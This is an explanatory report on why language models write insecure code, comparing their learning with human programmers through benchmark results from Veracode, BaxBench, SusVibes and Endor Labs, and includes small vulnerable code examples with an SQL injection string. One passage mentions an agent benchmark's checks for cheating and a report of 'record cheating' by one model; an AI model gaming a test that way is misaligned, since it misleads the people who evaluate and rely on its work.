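# Teaching code-generating models to write secure code, compared with training human programmers

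## Vulnerabilities, how they are counted, and how programmers and models learn

Secure coding means writing software that keeps doing what its owner intended even when somebody tries to abuse it. For more than twenty years, software makers have tried to get programmers to do this through courses, automatic code checkers, development processes and safer programming languages. Language models now write much of the world's code, and they often leave security out unless someone asks for it. Whether the methods that helped people also help models depends on what goes wrong in each case, and one small program illustrates much of what goes wrong.

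The Python function below looks up an item belonging to a user. It builds a query in SQL, the standard language for working with databases, by inserting the user's input directly into the query's text.

```python
def find_item(db, owner, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner +
             "' AND name = '" + name + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

If Alice searches for `lamp`, she gets her lamp. Now suppose she types `name' OR 'a'='a`, an attack string from MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. The quotation mark after `name` closes the text early, and the rest of her input becomes part of the command:

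```sql
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'alice' AND name = 'name' OR 'a'='a'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, and 'a' always equals 'a', so the condition is true for every row and Alice receives everyone's items. This attack is called SQL injection, and on database servers that accept several commands at once, a slightly longer string can also delete the items.

The usual fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with placeholders and sends the values separately, so the database treats them as data whatever characters they contain.

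```python
def find_item(db, owner, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (owner, name)).fetchall()
```

An ordinary functional test stores a lamp for Alice, calls the function and checks that it returns the lamp. Both versions pass. Both would also serve honest customers for years without a complaint, because they behave differently only on input that hardly any honest customer types. So a programmer who learns from whether the code works gets no correction here, and neither does a model rewarded in training for working code.

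A customer might still expose the flaw by accident, because an item called "O'Reilly mug" contains an apostrophe and crashes the first version. But the crash looks like a formatting bug, and the quick repair is to delete apostrophes from the input. MITRE uses the same surname to show that deleting the apostrophe might reduce the risk of injection but makes the program store the wrong name.

### Four ways of counting flaws

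A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to read, change or disrupt something they should not. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* page reproduces the official definition for the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which describes a weakness that harms "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" when exploited. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the non-profit MITRE, is the standard numbered catalogue of kinds of flaw. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. A CWE number identifies a kind of mistake, but a program that contains the mistake is not necessarily open to attack. If `find_item` only received names from a fixed list inside the program, the first version would still contain the SQL injection pattern, but nobody could exploit it.

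The easiest way to count vulnerabilities is to run a static analyzer, a program that searches source code for suspicious patterns or data flows without running it. Each warning, called an alert, identifies a line of code and the rule it broke. The main problem with this method is the gap between pattern and danger. Alerts overcount because a rule matches its pattern whether or not an attacker can reach the code. They also undercount because no pattern reveals a missing permission check. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot in which an analyzer found the expected flaw in 18 percent of samples, while people reading the same code found it in 74 percent. In *SPLASH* (2026), analyzers flagged 15 percent of the insecure working programs and 12 percent of the secure ones, so their alerts barely distinguished the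 two groups. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, raises the same objection, describing a static label as "a property of the checker".

Attacking the running program gives firmer evidence. CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small tasks covering 31 CWEs, pairs each task with a functional test and a security test that feeds the program a hostile input. Each task also comes with two reference solutions, one of which passes only the functional test, so every task has a working but insecure answer, as `find_item` does. BaxBench, another benchmark, asks for whole web applications and attacks them over the network with real exploits. A successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability, though it may exaggerate the danger if the code would never receive hostile input where it will run. The larger problem is that a test covers only the attack its writer thought of, so a program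 that resists it may still be vulnerable to another. A server that never starts also resists every attack, which is why Patir and colleagues don't count an application as secure merely because no exploit worked.

Human and machine judges can consider things that no test covers, but they also disagree. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave the same 50 model-written programs to two software engineers with eight and seven years of experience. The engineers agreed on 33. One rated 30 programs secure and the other 17, which puts the share of insecure programs at either 40 or 66 percent. A language model acting as judge agreed with each engineer a little over 70 percent of the time, more often than the engineers agreed with each other. That makes the model a tolerable substitute for an expert, but a strict judge will still overcount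 insecure programs and a lenient one will undercount them, and readers can't tell from the percentage alone which kind of judge produced it.

The last method is to count the vulnerabilities people report. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier and ties it to particular versions of particular software. Unlike benchmarks, these reports cover flaws in software that people actually use, but the count depends heavily on how hard people look. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, the number of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November by one tally, against 48,150 in the whole of 2025, and a researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributes most of what the company sees to searching with AI. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities from notable organisations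 in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic's bug-finding model Mythos. Much of the rise consists of old flaws that had gone unnoticed, and the total doesn't show how much comes from newly written bad code. Reports also miss private software almost entirely and lean towards popular products. Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of vulnerabilities, according to Cornelißen.

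### Two rates that can move in opposite directions

Most studies of models turn one of these counts into a percentage, and two of these percentages have similar names. The security pass rate is the share of tasks whose code shows none of the flaws tested for, whether or not the code works. The working-and-secure rate is the share of tasks whose code works and passes the security tests. Names vary between papers, and *RESCUE* (2025) calls these two rates SecureRate and SecurePass@k.

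Take an invented model that attempts 100 tasks before and after some security training.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 40 | 35 |
| Works but is vulnerable | 40 | 15 |
| Broken, no flaw found | 10 | 40 |
| Broken, flaw found | 10 | 10 |

The security pass rate rises from 50 percent to 75 percent, but the number of programs anyone could safely use falls from 40 to 35. The training breaks a lot of code, and broken code often has no security flaw for a test to find. Even a program that does nothing gets a perfect security score.

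Two other common measures are misleading in the same way. The share of working programs that are secure rises here from 50 percent (40 of 80) to 70 percent (35 of 50). The functionality-security gap, which is the share of programs that work but are vulnerable, shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15.

Tests of real models show a similar pattern. Lunghi and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-72B repair its own code using an analyzer's report. On one set of tasks, the share of programs judged safe rose from 42.0 to 69.9 percent, but the share that worked fell from 82.6 to 52.1 percent, and the share that were both safe and working fell from 34.7 to 30.6 percent. Patir and colleagues had a smaller Qwen model criticise and rewrite its own answers. The share of its working programs that were secure rose from 59.8 to 75.9 percent, while the share of all programs that were both working and secure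 fell from 41.2 to 37.0 percent. In one task, the program had to reproduce the output of a system command. The rewritten version avoided the dangerous call by listing the directory another way, which stopped the attack but failed the functional test. Neither drop in the combined share was statistically significant, so the results suggest that these methods produced no extra usable secure code, but not that they did harm.

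The number of attempts matters too. Researchers often generate n programs per task, count the b that are both working and secure, and report the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs is among them:

1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. With k = 1, the score is b/n. If 10 of 100 programs for a task are good, the score is 10 percent for one attempt and more than 99.9 percent for fifty. The second figure means that at least one of the fifty programs is almost certainly good, which is of little use to a developer who accepts the first one or cannot tell which one is safe.

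### How programmers and models learn

A code model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, including public code. During pretraining, its developers adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This rewards predicting common code, whether or not that code is safe. If most programs that resemble `find_item` build their queries by concatenating strings, the model is trained to do the same. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states that a model trained on public human code reproduces that code's insecurity.

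The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or feedback, such as requests paired with good answers. Its effect on security depends on whether the people choosing the examples cared about security. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the obvious score is whether the tests pass. *DualGauge* (2025) notes that HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three of the standard collections of coding problems, contain no security tests. A reward based on such tests gives both versions of `find_item` the same score.

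Programmers learn from courses and by copying code, and the copying resembles pretraining. In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) took vulnerable snippets from top-ranked web tutorials and searched 64,415 open-source PHP projects for code with the same structure. They found 117 vulnerabilities that closely resembled the snippets. For most of these, the resemblance is the only evidence of copying, and two people can make the same mistake independently, but the team confirmed that eight SQL injections came from a single tutorial. The projects that copied from it are public, so future models can be pretrained on their code.

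Programmers also learn from code review and from the consequences of their mistakes, and a model has no automatic equivalent of either. A colleague who reviews the code may object to the glued query even though it works, and a programmer whose query leaks a customer database is likely to remember it. When an attacker exploits model-written code, the model's weights don't change unless a developer uses the incident as training data.

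### Not knowing, and not doing it unasked

Insecure code looks the same whether the programmer had never heard of parameterised queries or could explain them well but didn't use one. The first programmer needs teaching, but teaching the second the same thing again will probably achieve very little.

The clearest human evidence on the first failure comes from a programming contest in which teams built a program and then attacked each other's. In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) examined 94 entries, about three quarters of them from teams finishing a series of online courses that included software security and cryptography. Simple slips appeared in 21 percent of entries, while 78 percent contained a vulnerability caused by misunderstanding a security concept. In 45 percent, the team never attempted some less intuitive requirement. Several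 teams, for instance, encrypted their data but did nothing to stop an attacker from altering it. Because the contest had told everyone that security mattered, these failures largely reflected a lack of knowledge rather than motivation, even among people who had just taken the courses.

With models, the evidence points more towards the second failure. "Knowing" here means only that a model answers correctly when asked. Patir and colleagues asked four systems 6,382 questions about secure-coding rules. The lowest average score on any rulebook was 86 percent, far above the rate at which the same systems wrote working, secure code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) showed five older or cheaper models their own code, which a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable, and asked for a security review. The models identified the flaw in 70 of 89 cases. That figure should be treated with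 some caution because every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "yes, vulnerable" would have scored 100 percent. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company whose tool produced the proofs.

A model can also do well on a quiz despite gaps in its knowledge. Patir and colleagues describe two failures by the same security-trained model. In one, it put user input into a web page without protection, although it could explain the protection when asked. In the other, it had to stop an attacker from inserting line breaks into a web server's reply, but it checked the input for valid text encoding, which does not exclude line breaks. In this second case, the model tried to secure the program but did not know which property to check.

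A security norm is the habit of writing secure code without being told to, as distinct from knowing how. A programmer with this habit types the placeholder without stopping to decide. A model with it is likely to produce the parameterised version when asked simply for a lookup function. A norm would fix the unprotected web page but not the line breaks. In practice, one can tell whether a flaw comes from a missing norm or missing knowledge by asking for secure code and seeing whether the flaw goes away.

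The distinction between them is not always clear. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *SecReason* (2026), 17 to 67 percent of the reasoning behind insecure answers on CWEval mentioned security terms, depending on the model. A habit can also go too far. Patir and colleagues describe a model that replaced an encryption method with a more modern one, producing files that the rest of the system could not decrypt.

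## How often models write vulnerable code when security is not mentioned

In 2021, researchers at New York University had GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, complete programs where well-known flaws were likely, and about 40 percent of the results were vulnerable. Copilot's original model is long obsolete, so that figure is mainly of historical interest. Later tests have used the same basic method of requesting a feature without mentioning security, then checking the resulting code.

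The longest series of such tests began in July 2025 and comes from Veracode, a company that sells code analyzers. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of flaw. In each task the model writes a function from a comment describing it. As with `find_item`, both a secure and an insecure version would work. Veracode then runs its own static analyzer on the code and reports a security pass rate.

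The share of answers that passed Veracode's security tests hardly changed for a year. Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) found security flaws in 45 percent of answers across more than 100 models, a pass rate of 55 percent. The average pass rate was again 55 percent in spring 2026 and, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), 56 percent in July. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced a rise to 62 percent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73 percent. The weakest models in that round scored between 44 and 50 percent, according to Vonk's (2026) blog post *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

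The rates vary widely between kinds of flaw, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the July rates come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) and the October rates from Vonk. The second-to-last row is a plain average of the four rates above it.

| Security pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
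| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Plain average of the four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Average Veracode published | 55% | 56% | 62% |

A model will usually write a parameterised database query without being told to, but the same model will usually fail to sanitise a visitor's text before writing it into a web page or log file.

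### Why some flaws are easier to avoid than others

A programmer only has to choose a modern algorithm over an outdated one to avoid weak cryptography, wherever the data came from. SQL injection does depend on hostile input, but the standard fix, a placeholder, makes any value safe. Whoever writes `find_item` therefore doesn't have to know whether `name` came from a stranger or from a fixed list inside the program.

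Cross-site scripting takes a little more thought to prevent. An attacker submits text that contains a script, the site inserts the text into a page, and the script runs in other visitors' browsers. There is often a safe habit here too, such as assigning the text to `textContent` in JavaScript, which displays it as plain text, rather than to `innerHTML`, which lets the browser interpret it as part of the page. Many modern web frameworks neutralise inserted text by default, and Vonk attributes the small rise from 15 to 18 percent to models having seen more code of this kind. But the right protection depends on where in the page the text appears, and sometimes a site needs to insert formatting.

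Log injection has no equally familiar fix. This line looks harmless:

```python
log.info("Login failed for " + username)
```

If the attacker's username contains a line break followed by `INFO Login succeeded for admin`, the log will contain a second line, and anyone who investigates later will read about an administrator login that never happened. To prevent this, the programmer has to realise that `username` comes from outside the program and that logs are worth attacking, and then encode or remove the line breaks.

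Veracode attributes the split to models being good at recognising local patterns but bad at following data through a program. A value may pass through several functions and a database before it reaches the page or the log, and only someone who has followed it all the way knows that it is dangerous. That is surely part of the difficulty in large programs, but it is a less convincing explanation of these results, because each task asks for a single function, where there is little to trace. Another possibility is that models have a security norm for database queries but not for logs. Public code and tutorials contain far more warnings about SQL injection than about log injection. Veracode can't separate the two explanations, because it never asked the models for secure code to see whether the flaw went away.

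Some of the failures may also be false alarms from the analyzer. If a company's logging system encodes line breaks automatically, the line above is safe as written, but an analyzer that examines only the function cannot detect this. The low rate for log injection is therefore better evidence that models leave out a protective step than that an attacker could exploit seven in eight of the results.

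The programming language matters almost as much as the kind of flaw. In the spring round, models passed 62 percent of the Python tasks, 58 percent of the C# tasks and 57 percent of the JavaScript tasks, but only 29 percent of the Java tasks. The Java pass rate rose to 31 percent by October. Veracode suspects that models imitate the large amount of old Java code in public repositories, much of which predates current security practice. This fits with how pretraining works, but Veracode hasn't tested it by changing what a model trains on.

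### How far to trust the Veracode figures

These results give people a reason to buy the kind of product Veracode sells, and Veracode used its own product to score the code, so the absolute scores call for some caution. Comparisons between models are less of a concern because Veracode used the same analyzer for all of them.

A pass also doesn't mean the code works. Veracode contrasts its security rate with a "syntax pass rate", which has risen from about 50 percent in 2023 to nearly 100 percent, and sometimes describes the difference between the two as the gap between working code and secure code. But code with correct syntax may still do the wrong thing, and the series never measures how often code both works and is secure.

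Vonk found a more puzzling inconsistency in the October ranking. The 18 individual scores average 62.1 percent, as reported, but the scores for the four kinds of flaw average 50.4 percent and those for the four languages average 52.9 percent. Vonk points out that different numbers of tasks in each category might account for this, and the October post doesn't give those numbers. But the design Veracode described in spring has exactly 20 tasks for each kind of flaw and 20 for each language, so all three averages should be the same.

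The breakdowns most likely cover different models from the overall average. In July, Veracode reported averages of 53 percent for large models and 51 percent for both medium and small ones, but an overall average of 56 percent. An overall average can't be higher than the averages of all the groups it combines. The figures would be consistent if the overall average covered only the newest models and the breakdowns covered every model since the series began. In that case, the rates for each flaw would barely change even if the newest models had improved a great deal.

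The newest models appear to have improved on the hard flaws, cross-site scripting and log injection. A score of 73 percent means passing about 58 of the 80 tasks. Only 40 tasks concern cryptography or SQL injection, so even a model that passed all of those must have passed at least 18 of the other 40. That is 45 percent, about three times the rate in the published table. If the October round kept the balanced set of tasks, as this calculation assumes, the common view that models have improved only on the easy flaws is wrong about the best models.

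The October announcement also described 73 percent as breaking a "previous high of 68%", which was GPT-5.5's score in July 2026. But in November 2025 Veracode (2025) had reported 72 percent for GPT-5 Mini, then the highest score it had recorded, and Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) still listed "last year's leader" at 72 percent. The new record is one point higher than that. If each model tried each task once, there may be no improvement, because 58 out of 80 is 72.5 percent, which can be rounded to 72 or 73.

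With so few tasks, differences of this size mean little anyway. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the usual 95 percent interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.73 and n = 80, this gives an interval of 63 to 83 percent. A different set of 80 similar tasks could easily have put Opus 5.5 level with GPT-5.5, or ten points further ahead. The interval doesn't cover the larger uncertainty about flaws outside the four chosen kinds, such as missing permission checks.

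Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so the six-point rise in the average partly reflects the change in which models were tested. Following one family is more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49 percent in October 2025. Opus 4.8 scored 62 percent in July 2026, according to Underhill (2026), in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, and Opus 5.5 scored 73 percent three months later. A gain of 24 points in a year is too large to attribute to the choice of tasks. OpenAI's models showed no similar gain, since GPT-5 already scored 70 percent in 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower.

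### Tests that attack the program

Veracode's tasks are small, and nobody runs the code the models write. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server and answers requests. It combines each of 28 specifications, for things like a discussion forum or a store for credit card numbers, with 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. The model writes the application, and the benchmark runs it in an isolated environment and sends it ordinary requests to see whether it works. The benchmark then tries exploits that security experts prepared and searches the application's database for problems like badly stored passwords.

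One of the specifications is for a calculator that takes a sum as text, such as `2+3`, and returns the answer from a server. Most languages can do this with very little code by running the text as a program, as with `eval(expression)` in Python. This gives the right answer to every sum, but it also lets a visitor run any other code on the owner's server. A safe version has to check the text first, and it was about 15 percent longer. Over all the tasks, secure solutions were only about 6 percent longer than vulnerable ones.

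The best of 11 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, produced a working and secure application in 35 percent of tasks. For each model, the exploits succeeded against roughly half of the applications that worked. In less popular frameworks, fewer applications worked and a larger share of the working ones were vulnerable. The scores are from early 2025, and every model tested is now several generations old. The share of exploitable applications is still a useful check on Veracode's results from the same year, because Veracode used an analyzer to look for four flaws in short functions, while this test ran real attacks on complete applications. Both methods found vulnerabilities about half the time.

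The rate is much worse in SusVibes, a benchmark for coding agents introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and built from the history of real open-source projects. Each task starts from a change that fixed a vulnerability. The team takes the version just before the fix, deletes the vulnerable feature, and has a language model describe what the feature should do. An agent then has to write the feature again inside the project, which averages about 236,000 lines of code. The project's existing tests check that the feature works, and the tests added with the fix check whether the old vulnerability has come back. To check the tests themselves, the team requires the original human-written version to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version to pass both.

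In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular Python web framework. Checking a password is deliberately slow. When a username doesn't exist, Django does equally slow dummy work so that response times don't reveal whether an account exists. The function has to do the same when an account exists but has no usable password. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 instead wrote a function that rejected these logins immediately. Every login still gave the correct result, but an attacker could identify these accounts by timing the responses.

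Zhao and colleagues tested four models in each of three agent programs. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent wrote a working feature in 57.0 percent of the 186 tasks, but the feature both worked and was secure in only 11.8 percent of the tasks, so about four in five of its working features were vulnerable. Gemini 3 Pro, also in SWE-agent, had the highest rate of features that were both working and secure, at 12.9 percent.

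Every task in SusVibes comes from a place where a human programmer is known to have made a security mistake, so the results do not show that four-fifths of all agent-written code is vulnerable. The original programmers would, by construction, score zero on the benchmark. A security test written for one particular fix may also reject a different but equally secure solution, although the team checked all the security tests by hand and rewrote the ones that were too specific. The agents' instructions included a light, general reminder to consider security, so the scores do not quite reflect default behavior and might have been lower without it.

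Zhao and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks includes SecureAgentBench, which also tests agents on real repositories. Its reference solutions change about 43 lines on average and cover 11 CWEs, compared with 175 lines and 79 CWEs in SusVibes. Longer changes give an agent more places to make mistakes.

Newer models do considerably better on SusVibes. The security company Endor Labs runs a version with 200 tasks. In June 2026, its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed 21 combinations of model and agent program, and the best, GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor, wrote working and secure code for 24.0 percent of tasks. By September, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported 37.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, with 87.2 percent of its features working and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just behind. The sampling error on such a score is about seven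 points either way, too small to explain the gain.

The scores are also uncertain because the real fixes are public, so an agent might look up or remember the answer instead of working it out. Endor Labs cleans the workspace and checks automatically for cheating, and the headline of *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) refers to "record cheating" by that model. Published scores have also changed. Between April and June 2026, Endor Labs' scores for Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor fell from 91.1 to 79.9 percent for working features and from 22.9 to 18.4 percent for features that were both working and secure. Endor Labs, like Veracode, sells products that address the problem it measures.

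*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in which Ilya Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, a test that uses short snippets. The models solved 83 to 95 percent of the tasks, compared with 44 to 61 percent for an earlier generation, but only 24 to 36 percent of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx paid for the study but said it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions.

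Those four models did worse in Endor Labs' tests, where their best rates for code that was both working and secure were 15 to 24 percent. Lagonsin doesn't separate the results for the two benchmarks, so the snippets may have raised the range Lagonsin reports. Both sets of tests still show that by mid-2026, leading models could build most of the features they were asked for, but that most of what they built was vulnerable on tasks chosen because they make security mistakes likely.

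### Whether more capable models are safer

Size alone has made very little difference. In July 2026, the models Veracode counts as large (more than 100 billion parameters) averaged 53.3 percent, and those it counts as small (fewer than 20 billion) averaged 51.1 percent. By October the gap had widened to 55 against 51 percent, according to Vonk. Specialising in code didn't help either. Coding models averaged 51 percent in July, and general-purpose models averaged 52 percent.

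Reasoning seems to help more, at least in some models. Models that write out their reasoning before answering averaged 56 percent in July, against 51 percent for the others. The October 2025 tests allow a closer comparison. GPT-5 passed 70 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5-chat, a version without the reasoning, passed 52 percent. With 80 tasks each, that 18-point difference is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the advantage is probably real but might be quite small. Veracode says the reasoning models check their own output before committing to it, but the two versions may differ in other ways too. The advantage also didn't carry over reliably to later models. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same as the much older GPT-4.1.

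Results on BaxBench are similarly mixed. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, wrote the most working applications, but three others, including the non-reasoning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a higher rate of applications that were both working and secure. In Kabanov's study, telling models to reason harder halved the number of working solutions without making the code more secure. Lagonsin reports that several times a model listed the exact defence in its planning notes but still wrote the vulnerable version, so extra reasoning evidently does little in such cases.

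The effect of general ability is harder to assess, because more capable models complete more difficult tasks, which may be harder to secure. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared models only on the tasks that all of them had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest of the four models at programming, had the highest share of secure solutions on those tasks, at 30.4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest, had the lowest, at 18.3 percent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks in any agent program, so the comparison covers only a few dozen features. It is decent evidence that greater skill at building features didn't make models' code more secure in 2025, but weak evidence that it made the code less secure.

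The 2026 results suggest the opposite. The table shows Endor Labs' scores for Anthropic's models, all run in Claude Code, the company's own agent program. The last two columns are derived from the first two.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code | Works but is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% | 39.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% | 60.3% |
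| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% | 59.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | 49.8% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the models became much better at building features, but the secure share of their working code stayed the same, so they produced more secure code only because more of their code worked. The secure share then began to rise, and it roughly doubled with Fable 5.1. Endor Labs notes that this improvement didn't come from extra time or longer output, as the model works about as fast as Fable 5. The scores alone aren't enough to explain why it improved. The cause could be better general ability, training aimed at security, or some of both.

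The agent program a model runs in can also affect the results. Fable 5 wrote a working and secure feature in 19.0 percent of tasks in its first test. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 29 percent when the model was run in Cursor a week later. For GPT-5.5, the agent program mostly affected whether the code worked. Its code worked in 84.9 percent of tasks in Cursor and 62.6 percent in OpenAI's Codex, but the share that was both working and secure was nearly the same, at 24.0 and 22.4 percent. A difference of a few points between two models can therefore come from the agent programs they ran in.

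A better model can still leave its users with more vulnerable code. Fable 5.1 writes a working but vulnerable feature in about half of the tasks, compared with 39 percent for Sonnet 4, whose features more often failed outright and so would not have been used. Haynes estimates the cost of each secure solution from Fable 5.1 at about $10, and the cost of having people read everything it wrote in the test to identify those solutions at about $7,800.

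## How model-written code compares with human-written code

A model that leaves vulnerabilities in half of its programs would still be an improvement on programmers who left them in two thirds of theirs. Most benchmarks don't allow this comparison because they don't test people on the same tasks.

### The same function written twice

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo compared human-written and model-written versions of 787,562 functions. The human versions came from about 34,000 public GitHub projects, and each function had a short description of what it does. Three models received that description and the function's first line, which gives its name and inputs, and wrote their own versions. Semgrep, a static analyzer, then checked all four versions for security flaws. The table shows the share of functions with at least one alert.

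| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI model | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java but gpt-oss-20B for C, so its row doesn't show how one model performs in different languages.

The models did worst in Java. Writing sensitive information to log files and leaving debugging code in the program account for 62 percent of DeepSeek-Coder's Java alerts. The human Java code had 889 alerts in Semgrep's two highest severity grades and Qwen's had 1,409, while the other two models had about 7 and 11 times the human number.

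The Python totals make the human-written code look worse than it was. About half of its alerts were for missing checks for unusual conditions, which Semgrep mostly treats as minor. Without that category, GPT-3.5 Turbo's code had about three times as many alerts as the human code. It had six times as many for command injection, where an attacker's text reaches the operating system as part of a command. But all four sources of code had about 1,200 to 1,300 Python alerts each for SQL injection, so even these older models seem to have learned to use parameterised queries about as well as people have.

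In C, which leaves memory management to the programmer, human-written code had 13,565 severe alerts, compared with 11,491 for DeepSeek-Coder, 6,580 for Qwen and 5,941 for gpt-oss. Half of all alerts in the human-written C code were for the classic buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. The models' code had 23 to 51 percent fewer of these alerts but more for race conditions, where an attacker can, for example, swap a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it.

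### Per function or per line

These comparisons count alerts per function, and counting per line can give a different answer. Suppose a programmer and a model each write 1,000 functions, and an analyzer raises 100 alerts on each set. Both have the same number of alerts per function. But if the programmer's functions average 20 lines and the model's average 10, the programmer has 5 alerts per 1,000 lines and the model has 10.

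The models in this study wrote functions about half as long as the human ones. In C, this difference in length is enough to overturn part of the result. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's totals and average lengths.

| Author of C code | Average lines per function | Severe alerts per 1,000 functions | Severe alerts per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.4 | 48 | 1.8 |
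| gpt-oss-20B | 14.5 | 21 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.5 | 23 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7.1 | 41 | 5.8 |

Excluding minor alerts, code from all three models has fewer alerts per function than human-written code. Per line, only gpt-oss's code has fewer, and DeepSeek-Coder's has about three times as many as human-written code. When minor alerts are included, code from all three models has more alerts per line than human-written code.

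The better measure depends on why the models' functions are shorter. If a model does the same job in half the lines, alerts per function are the fairer count, because the software's owner needs the job done however many lines it takes. If the model left something out, the function isn't doing the same job, and neither count is fair. Improta and colleagues suspect the second explanation and think the missing lines include error handling and input checks, but they can't confirm this because they didn't run any of the code.

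In C, Qwen returned nothing for 6.6 percent of the tasks and code that the tools couldn't parse for another 9.5 percent. Both count as functions without alerts. Excluding empty and unparseable functions on both sides raises the share with an alert from 6.7 to 8.0 percent for Qwen and from 8.9 to 9.3 percent for people, which narrows Qwen's advantage from 2.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

The difference in length is much smaller for newer models. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 200 tasks in each language. Its functions were 79 to 99 percent as long as the human-written ones.

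| Share of functions | Human, any security alert | Opus 4.8, any security alert | Human, severe alert | Opus 4.8, severe alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Only the two Python differences are clearly larger than chance would produce, while the difference in all C alerts is borderline. Command injection again accounted for some of the Python alerts, 26 for Opus and 8 for people.

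The choice of tasks probably puts Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage. Each task had caused at least two of the older models to make the same kind of mistake, whereas the human version only had to be readable and reasonably substantial. If models share weaknesses, such tasks will expose them in a new model too. The test is good evidence that Opus still makes some of the same kinds of mistakes as the older models, but it can't show how Opus compares with people on ordinary work.

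### Finished code against first drafts

The comparison is between the models' first drafts and human-written functions from public projects, many of them popular. Colleagues may have reviewed the human code, users may have reported problems with it, and maintainers may have spent years fixing it.

Comparing a model's first drafts with reviewed human code can reverse the result. Suppose programmers put a flaw in 10 of every 100 first drafts, and review removes 4 of those flaws. A model with flaws in 8 of its 100 first drafts would look worse than the programmers, whose reviewed code has flaws in 6, even though its first drafts are safer than theirs. For anyone planning to use a model's code without review, reviewed human code is still the right comparison, because that is what the model's code would replace.

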